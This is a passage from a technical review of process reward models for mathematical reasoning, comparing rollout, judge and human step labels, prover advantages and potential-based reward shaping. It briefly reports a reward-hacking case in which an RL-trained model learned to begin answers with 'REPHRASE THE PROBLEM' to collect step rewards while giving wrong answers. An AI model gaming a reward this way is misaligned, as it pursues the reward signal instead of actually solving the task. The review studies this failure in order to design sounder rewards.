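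Havrilla and colleagues processed their labels further, so the formula describes their SORM only roughly. If a step was labelled positive, they labelled all earlier steps positive too. They counted a successful rollout only if it used the intermediate results already computed, which pushes the target towards $V^\pi_{\text{keep}}$. They also balanced positive and negative labels at each solution length, because otherwise the SORM learned to label early steps correct and late steps incorrect.

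### Testing the stepwise model

They tested the SORM against an ordinary ORM and a "balanced ORM", for which they equalised the number of correct and incorrect solutions to each question. The test solutions came from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, answering questions from GSM8K and from SVAMP, an easier set of word problems. Accuracy was as follows.

| | GSM8K 7B | GSM8K 13B | SVAMP 7B | SVAMP 13B |
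|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps: ORM | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Steps: balanced ORM | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Steps: SORM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Final answers: ORM | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Final answers: balanced ORM | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Final answers: SORM | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

On GSM8K with the 13B model, the SORM scored eight points higher than the ORM on steps but five points lower on final answers. Havrilla and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the ORM's tendency to give low scores on problems that its policy usually fails, which makes it poor at judging steps but good at predicting final answers. The gain on steps was much smaller on SVAMP, where the policies were stronger and the solutions shorter.

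The balanced ORM started every question at about 0.5, but this wasn't enough to fix the pessimism. If a policy solves a question at rate $p_0$, class balancing multiplies the odds by $(1-p_0)/p_0$, so the ideal score exceeds 0.5 exactly when $V^\pi(s) > p_0$. The balanced score therefore flags a step whenever the prefix has a lower value than the question alone. A correct but routine first step leaves the value at $p_0$, which puts the ideal score right at the cut-off, so small errors in the network determine whether the step passes.

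The comparison of steps has a weakness, because the "ground truth" for the test steps came from the same eight-rollout procedure as the SORM's training labels. The SORM was therefore tested on the quantity it had learned to predict, but the ORM was not. The choice of cut-off may also have hurt the ORM. With eight rollouts, a positive label becomes more likely than a negative one once $V^\pi$ exceeds $1-0.5^{1/8}$, or about 0.08. Havrilla and colleagues cut the ORM's score at 0.5 when they used it to locate errors. If they did the same here, even an ORM with perfect values would have marked every prefix between 0.08 and 0.5 as wrong, although most of those prefixes had positive labels. A lower cut-off might have closed some of the gap.

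Havrilla and colleagues labelled 257 steps from 64 GSM8K solutions by hand, and the test's automatic labels agreed with theirs 94 percent of the time. The SORM is therefore probably better at finding mistakes on GSM8K, but it is uncertain by how much, because it learned from labels with the same 6 percent of errors as the test.

### Rollouts, a judge and people

The agreement is much worse on harder problems. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, compares 7-billion-parameter verifiers trained on three sources of labels. The first source was hard labels from rollouts for 860,000 solutions, the second was a 72-billion-parameter judging model's labels for the same solutions, and the third was human labels for about 264,000 solutions from PRM800K.

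They tested the verifiers on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often the verifier finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a sound one. They also used each verifier to choose among eight solutions from a Qwen maths model on seven other sets of problems.

| Source of labels | GSM8K F1 | MATH F1 | OlympiadBench F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
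|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judging model | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Rollout labels gave the best result on the easy problems and by far the worst on the olympiad problems. We should expect this if the score is a value function, because a capable model rarely fails from a sound position in a grade-school problem but often fails eight times out of eight from one in an olympiad problem. The rollout-trained verifier accepted only 41.3 percent of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, while the judge-trained one accepted 97.1 percent. The comparison between rollouts and the judge is better controlled than the comparison with human labels, because the rollouts and the judge labelled the same solutions. The human labels were fewer and belonged to different solutions.

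Zhang and colleagues conclude that training a PRM on rollouts confuses the correctness of a step with its value. When they required more of the eight rollouts to succeed before a step counted as correct, results got steadily worse on both tests. This fits their conclusion, since a stricter rule labels more sound steps as incorrect because their values are low.

The three verifiers rank in the opposite order on best-of-8, but the differences are small and a simple majority vote (66.2) beat them all. Zhang and colleagues checked correct answers from their policy by hand and found that many were reached through flawed steps, especially on the harder problems. Best-of-8 counts only the final answer, so it gives a verifier no credit for rightly marking down such a solution.

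They multiplied the scores of all steps, which worked against the rollout-trained verifier. Multiplying makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, but it makes little sense if the scores are values. If a solution's value goes 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 as the policy gets past the hard part, the product is 0.315, although the solution is certainly right. Using only the last score gave clearly better results for rollout-trained verifiers and worse ones for verifiers trained on human or judge labels. Checking which way of combining the scores works best is thus a fairly practical test of what they mean.

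### Taking the policy out of the labels

If dependence on a policy is noise, one remedy is to discard the labels that show it. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only when the rollouts and the judging model placed the first error at the same step. About 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions remained, and the verifier trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their released 7B model, trained on a larger filtered set, reached an F1 of 73.5. Its score no longer estimates any policy's value, because the filter removes the cases in which value and correctness disagree. Hard labels also did much better than soft ones after filtering, although the two had been about equal before. This is reasonable if the aim is correctness, because a soft label of 0.6 on a correct step only makes it harder for the verifier to learn to tell correct steps from incorrect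 ones.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, tried to correct the labels without a stronger judge. They first checked rollout labels from four models against the human marks in ProcessBench. The rollouts placed the first error too early mostly on questions the model seldom solved. When they placed it too late, the model had repaired the mistake for a step or two before failing for good. For the more capable Qwen models, late placements occurred mainly on questions they usually solved. These patterns match the two terms of the equation for $V^\pi$ above.

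Their correction divides a step's value by the model's success rate on the whole question:

$$\hat c(s) = \min\!\left(\frac{V^\pi(s)}{V^\pi(q)},\, 1\right),$$

where $q$ is the question alone. They apply it only to the two steps before the first one from which every rollout fails, and use hard labels further back. If a weak policy solves a question 20 percent of the time and still has a 20 percent chance after a correct first step, the corrected label is 1. The balanced ORM used the same reference point but put such a step at 0.5, on the borderline.

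The correction removes only some of the label's dependence on the policy. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two valid methods for a question and succeeds in 80 percent of attempts with the first and 20 percent with the second, so it solves the question half the time. The opening step of the second method is sound, but its corrected label is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the policy were equally good at both methods, the label would be 1.

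On ProcessBench, Ding and colleagues reached an average F1 of 56.8 with a verifier trained on rollouts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 59.1 after adding data from two larger models. A verifier trained on PRM800K, which has human labels, scored 56.5, but it made different kinds of errors. On OlympiadBench, the better of Ding and colleagues' two verifiers found 44.2 percent of the mistakes, against 35.7 percent for the human-trained one. It accepted only 47.8 percent of the error-free solutions, however, against 87.3 percent, so much of the pessimism on hard problems remained.

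Xie and colleagues deal with repaired mistakes separately. They use a judging model to check whether a later step in each successful rollout explicitly corrects the step in question. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. In the notation above, this replaces $V^\pi$ with something close to $V^\pi_{\text{keep}}$. The relabelling also made the labels less dependent on the policy. Across the seven models that supplied rollouts, F1 against human labels ranged from 0.521 to 0.698 before relabelling and from 0.680 to 0.731 after relabelling with a 7-billion-parameter judge. About a third of the labels still disagreed with the human ones.

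A judge can't detect the opposite error, where the policy fails from a sound step, by examining the rollouts, so Xie and colleagues rely on the verifier itself. They train it, replace every label that differs from its score by more than a set amount, and train again, three times over. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after retraining. Over the same stages, best-of-8 accuracy with a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 71.5 to 74.7 to 75.9 percent, level with majority voting (75.8). It isn't obvious what the final score estimates, since the training targets are partly the verifier's earlier scores.

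One of their examples also suggests that they blame the policy for too much. A solution correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23, and the verifier trained on uncorrected labels scores this step 0.403. They see this as a reflection of the policy's limitations. But the labels were hard labels from eight rollouts, so an exact score of 0.403 would mean that the policy finishes correctly only about 6 percent of the time:

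$$1-(1-0.403)^{1/8} \approx 0.06.$$

The remaining steps are to subtract 23 from 70 and convert the result back to base 3. A 7-billion-parameter maths model surely gets these right more than one time in sixteen. The low score is more likely an ordinary prediction error, which would be a fault under either reading.

Correctness labels also depend on their source. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use no rollouts, reference answers or human labels. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and use the probabilities that a language model gives those signs to judge where the first mistake is. A verifier trained on this signal doesn't depend on how any policy finishes solutions, but it does depend on the model that supplied the probabilities.

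Human annotators also disagree about whether steps are correct. In a study by Uesato and colleagues, pairs of annotators checked solutions with correct final answers and agreed 87 percent of the time on whether the working was sound. Most of these solutions were sound, so much of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was only 0.34. Even if a step's correctness doesn't depend on the policy, the available labels for it are far from perfect.

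### Choosing what to continue

The usual objection to the correctness view is that a search should keep the partial solutions most likely to lead to a correct answer. Suppose two prefixes contain no mistakes, but the policy finishes correctly 20 percent of the time from one and 90 percent of the time from the other. A perfect judge of correctness scores them equally, so a beam search that can keep only one must select arbitrarily. If only the final answer matters, the search should even keep a third prefix, containing a mistake that the policy corrects 70 percent of the time, over the mistake-free prefix with the 20 percent success rate.

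Uesato and colleagues ran into this problem when they chose solutions one step at a time instead of ranking complete ones. In many of the failures, a valid next step existed but the policy didn't sample it, and often all the sampled candidates made the same mistake. A correct prefix is of little use to a policy that can't continue from it. The ORM didn't solve this problem. Choosing step by step raised the final-answer error by about 3 points with the ORM and only 1 with the PRM.

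Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, give a verifier two outputs, one for each meaning. They train the first, $g$, on a judging model's labels of whether steps are correct, and the second, $h$, on estimates of the chance of eventual success. They then rank prefixes by

$$f(s) = g(s) + \beta\, h(s),$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the second output. They call the model BiRM, and they compared it with an ORM and a PRM in beam search. With a total of 100 samples, accuracy in percent was as follows.

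| Policy | GSM8K: ORM | PRM | BiRM | MATH-500: ORM | PRM | BiRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.6 | 53.0 | 53.9 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 88.4 | 91.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.7 | 80.3 | 85.4 | 41.1 | 42.3 | 46.1 |

For all three policies, the outcome-trained score guided the search better on GSM8K, and the correctness score guided it slightly better on MATH-500. The reply is therefore right about what a search needs, but a learned verifier may not provide it. The value is presumably harder to estimate on harder problems, and the PRM had the advantage of step labels from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model.

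Chen and colleagues take their formula from A*, a path-finding algorithm that adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance remaining. The analogy is loose because the two distances in A* cover different parts of the route, whereas a value already takes account of everything written so far. If the value $h$ were exact and only the final answer mattered, adding the correctness score $g$ would be unnecessary. The combination probably helps because the two outputs make different mistakes. On a benchmark of flawed solutions, the correctness score was better at detecting errors in early steps and a value model was better in late ones. For the value output, soft labels did slightly better than hard ones in best-of-N, but Zhang and colleagues found that hard labels were better for judging correctness.

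Havrilla and colleagues made a more direct comparison by having a model rewrite failed GSM8K solutions from a marked point onwards. In one version, the mark came after the step with the highest ORM score, where the model supposedly had its best chance of success. In the other, the SORM marked the first mistake. The first version fixed 14 percent of the failed solutions and the second fixed 21 percent. Continuing from the prefix with the highest value should in principle work best, but picking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to select one that is too high. Havrilla and colleagues also blame noise in the ORM's intermediate scores.

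The reply also supports only the value of the policy that will generate the remaining steps. Chen and colleagues built each generator and its verifier from the same base model, and they note that a verifier should also work on other kinds of reasoning. In their beam searches, the generating and deployed policies were closely matched, which is the most favourable case for an outcome-trained score.

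## Scoring steps by the progress of a deliberately different policy

If a score on a partial solution is some policy's value, a developer can still choose which policy. Setlur and colleagues score each step by how much it changes the success rate of a second policy, the prover ($\mu$). They choose the prover for how much its scores help the policy ($\pi$) that writes the solutions. They don't think a score should mainly judge whether a step is correct, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the right answer.

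The score of step $a$ after prefix $s$ is therefore the prover's advantage, $A^\mu(s,a)$. They call a verifier trained to predict this number a process advantage verifier, or PAV. In use, they add its score to an ordinary estimate of $\pi$'s own value and call the sum the effective reward:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the prover's opinion.

### Progress instead of value

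Suppose a prover succeeds 20 percent of the time from a question, and its success rate after each of three steps is 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. The middle step might only restate something. The advantages are +0.4, 0 and +0.4, which add up to 0.8. Every intermediate value enters this sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so for any solution of $T$ steps the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^\mu(s_t,a_t) = V^\mu(s_T) - V^\mu(s_0) = R - V^\mu(\text{question}).$$

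The prover's success rate on the question does not depend on what $\pi$ generates, so the solutions with the highest total are exactly the correct ones.

Values, unlike advantages, don't cancel when added together. In the example, the values after the three steps add up to 2.2. Another idle step at 0.6 would raise that total to 2.8 but leave the sum of the advantages at 0.8. If a solution stays at 0.6 for five steps and then gives a wrong answer, its values add up to 3.0, more than the correct solution's, although its advantages add up to −0.2.

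Setlur and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the prover's values instead of its advantages in reinforcement learning. The model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". One example asks for the value of $x^2+y^2-z^2+2xy$ at $x=-3$, $y=5$ and $z=-4$. The model restates the question, writes that it will plug in the values, and answers −2 instead of −12. A capable prover can still solve a problem after it has been rephrased, so the useless first step has a high value, but its advantage is about zero. The model kept doing this even though correct answers would have received more reward.

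Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the problem isn't specific to one experiment. In their counterexample, a policy chooses between two routes, b and c, and then makes a second choice that determines its reward. The reward is 1 or 0 on route b, and 2/3 or 1/2 on route c. Their $\mu$ takes route b and earns 0. If placed on route c, it would earn 1/2.

| Route, followed by the better choice | True reward | Sum of $Q^\mu$ | Sum of $A^\mu$ |
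|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximises the sum of $Q^\mu$ takes route c and loses a third of the available reward, because $\mu$ performs poorly on route b and so gives it a low value. The sums of $\mu$'s advantages, however, match the true rewards. In general, these sums differ from the true rewards by a constant, $\mu$'s expected reward, which is 0 here. The advantage function of any policy, even a bad one, can therefore serve as the reward without changing which policy is best.

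With a learned estimate of the advantages, the guarantee becomes approximate. Jia and colleagues bound the loss by

$$2H\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}} + \varepsilon_{\text{alg}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the estimate's mean squared error on its training distribution, and $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ is the shortfall of the optimisation itself. $C$ is the largest ratio between how often any policy takes a step and how often the training distribution contains it. For free-form text $C$ can be enormous, so the bound is more useful for showing what the method depends on than for predicting its error.

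### Potential-based reward shaping

The telescoping argument is older than language models. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a designer can add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ without changing the set of optimal policies. Here $\Phi$, the potential, can be any function of the state, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the extra terms add the same constant to every policy's return from a given starting state. Setting $\gamma=1$ and $\Phi=V^\mu$ gives the prover's advantage. *TACO* (2026) uses a reward of the same form to train models that call tools, with the correctness of a trial answer as the potential.

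In tasks that end, the theorem also requires the potential to be zero in every final state, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. $V^\mu$ breaks this rule, since the value of a finished solution is its reward. The violation happens to be harmless. If a learner receives the outcome reward plus $\alpha$ times the advantages, its total is

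$$R + \alpha\big(R - V^\mu(\text{question})\big) = (1+\alpha)R - \alpha V^\mu(\text{question}),$$

which still ranks solutions by $R$ alone.

Bonuses without this structure have no such protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus paid at every step can favour longer attempts or delay the end, and the rephrasing model received a bonus of that kind. To penalize idle steps, a designer can set $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an idle step at a potential of 0.6 receives $0.57 - 0.6 = -0.03$. *SHAPE* (2026) uses a length-dependent discount to train reasoning models.

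### Why the choice of prover still matters

Even if every policy's advantages lead to the same optimum, the choice of prover can still matter, partly because the theorem describes the best policy and not how long a learner takes to find it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* interprets a fixed potential as a way to initialise the learner's values. A good initial guess can save a lot of training, and without one, a language model that almost never reaches the right answer on a hard problem may get no useful signal.

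Setlur and colleagues also don't quite use the reward that Jia and colleagues analyse. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for all the rewards from that step onwards. If those rewards are advantages, their sum telescopes to $R - V^\mu(s)$, where $s$ is the prefix before the step. $V^\mu(s)$ is already fixed when the policy chooses the step, so it acts as a baseline, and the prover would affect only the noise in the update, not its average direction.

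Setlur and colleagues instead treat the prefixes as fixed, drawn from the previous version of the policy, and credit each step with its own advantage only. Their update is

$$\sum_{h} \nabla \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\,\Big(Q^\pi(s_h,a_h) + \alpha A^\mu(s_h,a_h)\Big).$$

Because nothing cancels here, the prover can pull $\pi$ towards steps that $\pi$ cannot yet exploit. The choice of prover can therefore make a large difference, but Jia and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover the method. Suppose $\pi$ always succeeds with one way of solving a problem and succeeds 80 percent of the time with another. The prover is bad at the first (advantage −0.2) and good at the second (advantage +0.4). At $\alpha = 3$, the effective rewards are 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0, so the update favours the way that works less often for $\pi$. This may help if $\pi$ then improves at the second way, but the calculation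 doesn't show that it will.

The same formula shows why $\pi$ shouldn't be its own prover in this kind of training. With $\mu = \pi$, the effective reward is

$$Q^\pi + \alpha A^\pi = (1+\alpha)A^\pi + V^\pi(s).$$

The last term is again a baseline, and the factor $1+\alpha$ only makes the update larger, so the update's average direction is the same as with the outcome reward alone.

### Weak, strong and complementary provers

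A different prover can be just as uninformative. In the flour problem, $\pi$ might open with the correct "8 − 2 = 6" or the incorrect "8 + 2 = 10". A very weak prover fails from both openings, so its value is about 0 after either. A very strong prover rereads the question, corrects the second opening and succeeds from both, so its value is about 1 after either. In both cases the two openings have nearly equal advantages. A prover that divides well but seldom rereads might succeed 90 percent of the time from the first opening and 10 percent from the second, so their advantages would differ by 0.8.

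Setlur and colleagues put this into a theorem about a single update. They assume exact knowledge of $Q^\pi$ and $A^\mu$ and a policy whose probabilities can change separately at every prefix. For a small learning rate $\eta$ and $\alpha = 1$, their derivation gives a lower bound on the improvement in $\pi$'s average success rate that is proportional to

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

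The variance is large when the prover's success depends strongly on which step $\pi$ takes. The product term measures alignment and is positive when the prover and $\pi$ do better after the same steps, and negative when a step that helps one hurts the other. Setlur and colleagues call a prover complementary if it distinguishes $\pi$'s steps better than $\pi$ does and isn't too misaligned with $\pi$. Such a prover can be weaker than $\pi$.

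The variance term promises too much, however. Suppose $\pi$ is equally likely to succeed after either of two openings. Making one of them more common can't immediately raise $\pi$'s success rate, however strongly the prover prefers it. To first order in $\eta$, the update changes the probability of a step by

$$\eta\,\pi(a\mid s)\big(A^\pi(s,a) + A^\mu(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[A^\mu(s,a')]\big).$$

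Multiplying this by what the step is worth to $\pi$ and adding up gives an improvement proportional to

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\pi(s,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

The alignment term remains, but the variance term is the variance of $\pi$'s own advantages. The printed proof gets the prover's variance by reversing a sign partway through, and it also reverses the sign of the alignment term in its last lines. A prover that distinguishes sharply between steps still helps, because large advantages increase the alignment term when the two policies agree. But if $\pi$ can't yet benefit from the steps that score well under the prover, any improvement has to come in later updates, once $\pi$ has learned to finish from those steps. A theorem about one update can't show that this happens, so the evidence for it has to come from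 experiments.

Setlur and colleagues recommend starting with best-of-$K$ versions of $\pi$ itself as provers. The best-of-$K$ formula gives their values directly. When $\pi$'s success rates are well below $1/K$, these provers multiply its advantages by about $K$. Setlur and colleagues conclude that the improvement can grow with $K^2$, but with the corrected variance term it grows with $K$. The table shows the difference between a prover's success rates after two possible steps.

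| $\pi$'s success rates after the two steps | $K=1$ | $K=4$ | $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.001 |

A large $K$ magnifies differences between step scores on problems that $\pi$ nearly always fails and shrinks them on problems it often solves, but it never changes the order of two steps from the same prefix. So a best-of-$K$ prover works mainly by changing how much weight different prefixes get in training, and no single $K$ is best for a set of problems of mixed difficulty.

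### A planted sequence

Setlur and colleagues first tested these ideas on a toy task. A small network generates sequences of up to ten tokens from a vocabulary of 15 and gets a reward of 1 if the pattern 3, 6, 0, 3, 5 appears anywhere in the sequence. The prover is a hand-written policy with an adjustable strength. When its latest tokens match the start of the pattern, it gives the pattern's next token extra weight and weights all other tokens equally. The paper prints five sample sequences for each of two strengths, and the pattern appears in two of the five at strength 15 and in all five at strength 100.

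Setlur and colleagues began with a network trained to imitate a policy of strength 5. With a prover of strength 10, it reached 100 percent accuracy in 350 updates, and they report a tenfold gain in sample efficiency over the outcome reward alone. Only provers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped, because weaker and stronger ones had advantages close to zero at most prefixes. After 100 updates, the chance of finding the pattern in at least one of N samples also grew five times faster with N. The network had learned to write parts of the pattern, which the outcome reward gives no credit for.

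This experiment is the cleanest evidence that the choice of prover matters, because the comparison run also had accurate feedback on every step, using $\pi$'s own values estimated from more than a hundred rollouts. The network ended up far better than its prover, so the method isn't just imitation. But all the useful provers were stronger than the network was at the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a weak prover can help a stronger policy.

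### Provers in beam search

For a realistic test, Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH. They trained a 9-billion-parameter verifier for each policy on more than 300,000 prefixes, with 20 rollouts per prefix. They used the effective reward to select which partial solutions the beam kept, and the estimate of $Q^\pi$ to select the final answer.

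With best-of-4 as the prover, this search was 8 to 10 percent more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. According to the results section, it matched the accuracy of best-of-128 with a tenth of the compute for the 2B and 9B policies and a fifth for the 27B policy. The abstract gives a smaller gain in compute efficiency, of 1.5 to 5 times. Adding the prover's advantage made beam search about eight times as efficient as ranking by $Q^\pi$ alone.

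They argue that a beam ranked by value alone commits too early. In one example, a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 stays in the beam because it follows a promising prefix, while a step that raises the chance by 0.20 from a worse prefix drops out. Keeping the prefix with the highest value would still be right if $\pi$ had to finish alone from a single prefix, but a search that continues for many rounds benefits from variety. With the combined score, the beam did contain a correct solution more often.

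Variety may not explain all of the gain in search. Some of it probably comes from compensating for errors in the learned values. Setlur and colleagues calculated the best-of-4 values from the learned estimate of $Q^\pi$, so the combined score used only that estimate, before and after the step. Yet at every stage of the solution, the combined score was better than the learned $Q^\pi$ at predicting whether the 9B policy would finish correctly. No score computed from the prefix could predict this better than an exact $Q^\pi$, which is the probability that $\pi$ will succeed from that prefix.

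The experiments that varied the prover broadly support choosing one of intermediate strength. For the 2B policy, a best-of-4 prover beat both best-of-2 and best-of-32 at every beam size. When the three models served as one another's provers, the 2B policy did best with the 9B prover and the 9B policy with the 27B prover. The 27B policy did better with the 9B prover than with itself as prover. Setlur and colleagues take this last result as evidence that a weaker prover can help a stronger policy. It does show that, but the only equally strong prover tested was the 27B policy itself, so the benefit may have come from using a different model rather than a weaker one.

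A policy's own advantages are still useful in search. When Setlur and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ with each policy as its own prover, values between 0.2 and 0.6 gave better results than $Q^\pi$ alone. The argument that these advantages add nothing applies only to policy gradients, where a term that depends only on the prefix averages out. Beam search compares steps from different prefixes, so the term changes the ranking.

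### Provers in reinforcement learning

Setlur and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B policies with the effective reward. They fine-tuned each policy on its own correct solutions, then applied REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, for 10,000 updates with the 2B policy and 5,000 with the 9B policy. Accuracy on MATH rose by 11 percent for the 2B policy and 15 percent for the 9B policy, in both cases over 7 percent more than with the outcome reward alone. The 2B policy also matched the accuracy of its outcome-only run with about a sixth of the training samples.

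Policies trained with a prover kept more variety in their solutions than those trained on outcomes alone. With up to 128 samples per problem, the prover-trained 2B policy was over 7 percent more likely to produce at least one correct solution than the outcome-only policy. With 64 or more samples, the outcome-only policy did worse on this measure than the fine-tuned model did before reinforcement learning. Combined with search, the prover-trained policy also solved many problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. An outcome reward penalizes every step of a failed solution, but a prover can still reward a good step in one, so $\pi$ keeps sampling that step.

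The fine-tuned 2B model was the best prover for both policies. For the 9B policy, this is the paper's clearest case of a weaker prover performing better, although the alternative was again closely related to the policy, being the fine-tuned 9B model from which it had started. The 2B policy had started from the same model that served as its best prover. This fits poorly with the advice to choose a different policy, because the prover's advantages must at first have been nearly the same as the policy's own. They diverged during training, since the prover stayed fixed and the policy soon surpassed it.

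Feedback on every step may also have helped regardless of which policy it came from, because a learned advantage is less noisy than the outcome of a single attempt. The Gemma experiments, unlike the toy task, had no comparison run with accurate estimates of $\pi$'s own advantages, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the choice of prover. Setlur and colleagues also say they don't know how to automatically design a good prover for a policy that keeps changing.

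### Later tests

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, apply the idea to models that reason at length before answering. They divide the reasoning into episodes, which are roughly separate attempts or checks, and reward each episode for how much it raises the success rate of a "meta-prover". The meta-prover uses the same network as $\pi$ but is a different policy, because it is prompted that time is up and it must answer at once. This choice makes sense because a model with thousands of tokens left can recover from most mistakes, so its own value may barely change from one episode to the next. Its success rate when it must answer immediately shows whether the reasoning so far has been useful.

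Qu and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models and averaged accuracy over five sets of maths problems. One model went from 54.5 to 55.0 percent with outcome rewards alone and to 55.9 percent with the progress bonus. The other went from 44.9 to 46.0 percent with outcome rewards alone and to 47.1 percent with the bonus. They correctly describe the improvement with the bonus as two to three times that of outcome-only training, but the difference is only about one percentage point. The bonus also made the models about 1.5 times as token-efficient. A plain length penalty, which they tried on the first model, cut accuracy to 50.8 percent.

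*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) independently compares two sets of training labels for 80,000 solutions. The first set consists of success rates over eight rollouts from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The second adds to these the advantages of a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, used as the prover. A verifier trained on the second set had an average F1 of 36.6 on ProcessBench, against 27.7 for one trained on the first. Its best-of-8 accuracy on MATH-500 was 47.2 percent against 45.4, a difference of only nine problems.

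ProcessBench tests whether a verifier finds the first incorrect step, so the gain there is unexpected for PAVs, which aren't meant to judge correctness. On the MATH part of the benchmark, the two verifiers ranked correct steps above incorrect ones equally well across all solutions (0.757 and 0.759, where 0.5 is chance). The advantage probably helps to locate errors within a solution, since a drop in the success rate marks the step where the reasoning went wrong, whereas a low value may only mean that the problem is hard.

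The second set of labels took 2.38 times as many generated tokens as the first. A separate prover also creates a coverage problem. Setlur and colleagues collected a prover's training prefixes from solutions the prover had written, but in use the verifier scores prefixes written by $\pi$. The more the two policies differ, the more often the verifier has to estimate the prover's success rate from text the prover would rarely have produced.

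## How wrong the probability is when another policy continues

An ordinary outcome-trained verifier also has to score unfamiliar text when people use it on a policy that didn't generate its training data. Let $\pi$ be the generating policy and $\pi'$ the deployed one. If the verifier gives a partial solution by $\pi'$ a score of 0.7, it is tempting to conclude that $\pi'$ has a 70 percent chance of finishing correctly. This can be wrong for two reasons, which Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate by writing the error as a sum:

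$$v(s) - V^{\pi'}(s) = \big(v(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\big) + \big(V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi'}(s)\big),$$

where $v(s)$ is the score. The first bracket is an error of fit, which arises when the verifier hasn't learned $\pi$'s success rate accurately. The second is an error of target, which arises because $\pi$ and $\pi'$ have different success rates. Qiao and colleagues call them "PRM uncertainty" and "policy uncertainty", but the second isn't really an uncertainty. It is a fixed difference between two numbers, and knowing both numbers exactly wouldn't remove it.

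In the flour problem, policy A finishes correctly from "8 − 2 = 6" 2 times in 10 and policy B 9 times in 10. If a verifier trained on A's solutions gives this prefix 0.25 and B then continues, the error of fit is 0.25 − 0.2 = +0.05 and the error of target is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. Training on more of A's solutions would bring the score down to 0.2, which is a better estimate for A and a slightly worse one for B.

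### Fit and coverage

The error of fit depends on coverage, the degree to which the training data contain the partial solutions that the deployed policy writes. An ORM sees each prefix about as often as $\pi$ writes it, so a mistake about a rare prefix costs little in training. Suppose $\pi$ opens a problem in a certain way once in 10,000 attempts and $\pi'$ does so half the time. If the score for that opening is off by 1, the worst possible error, this adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error over $\pi$'s openings but 0.5 to the error over those of $\pi'$. In general, if $d(s)$ and $d'(s)$ are the frequencies with which the two policies write $s$, then

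$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d'}\big[(v-V^\pi)^2\big] \le C\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[(v-V^\pi)^2\big], \qquad C = \max_s \frac{d'(s)}{d(s)}.$$

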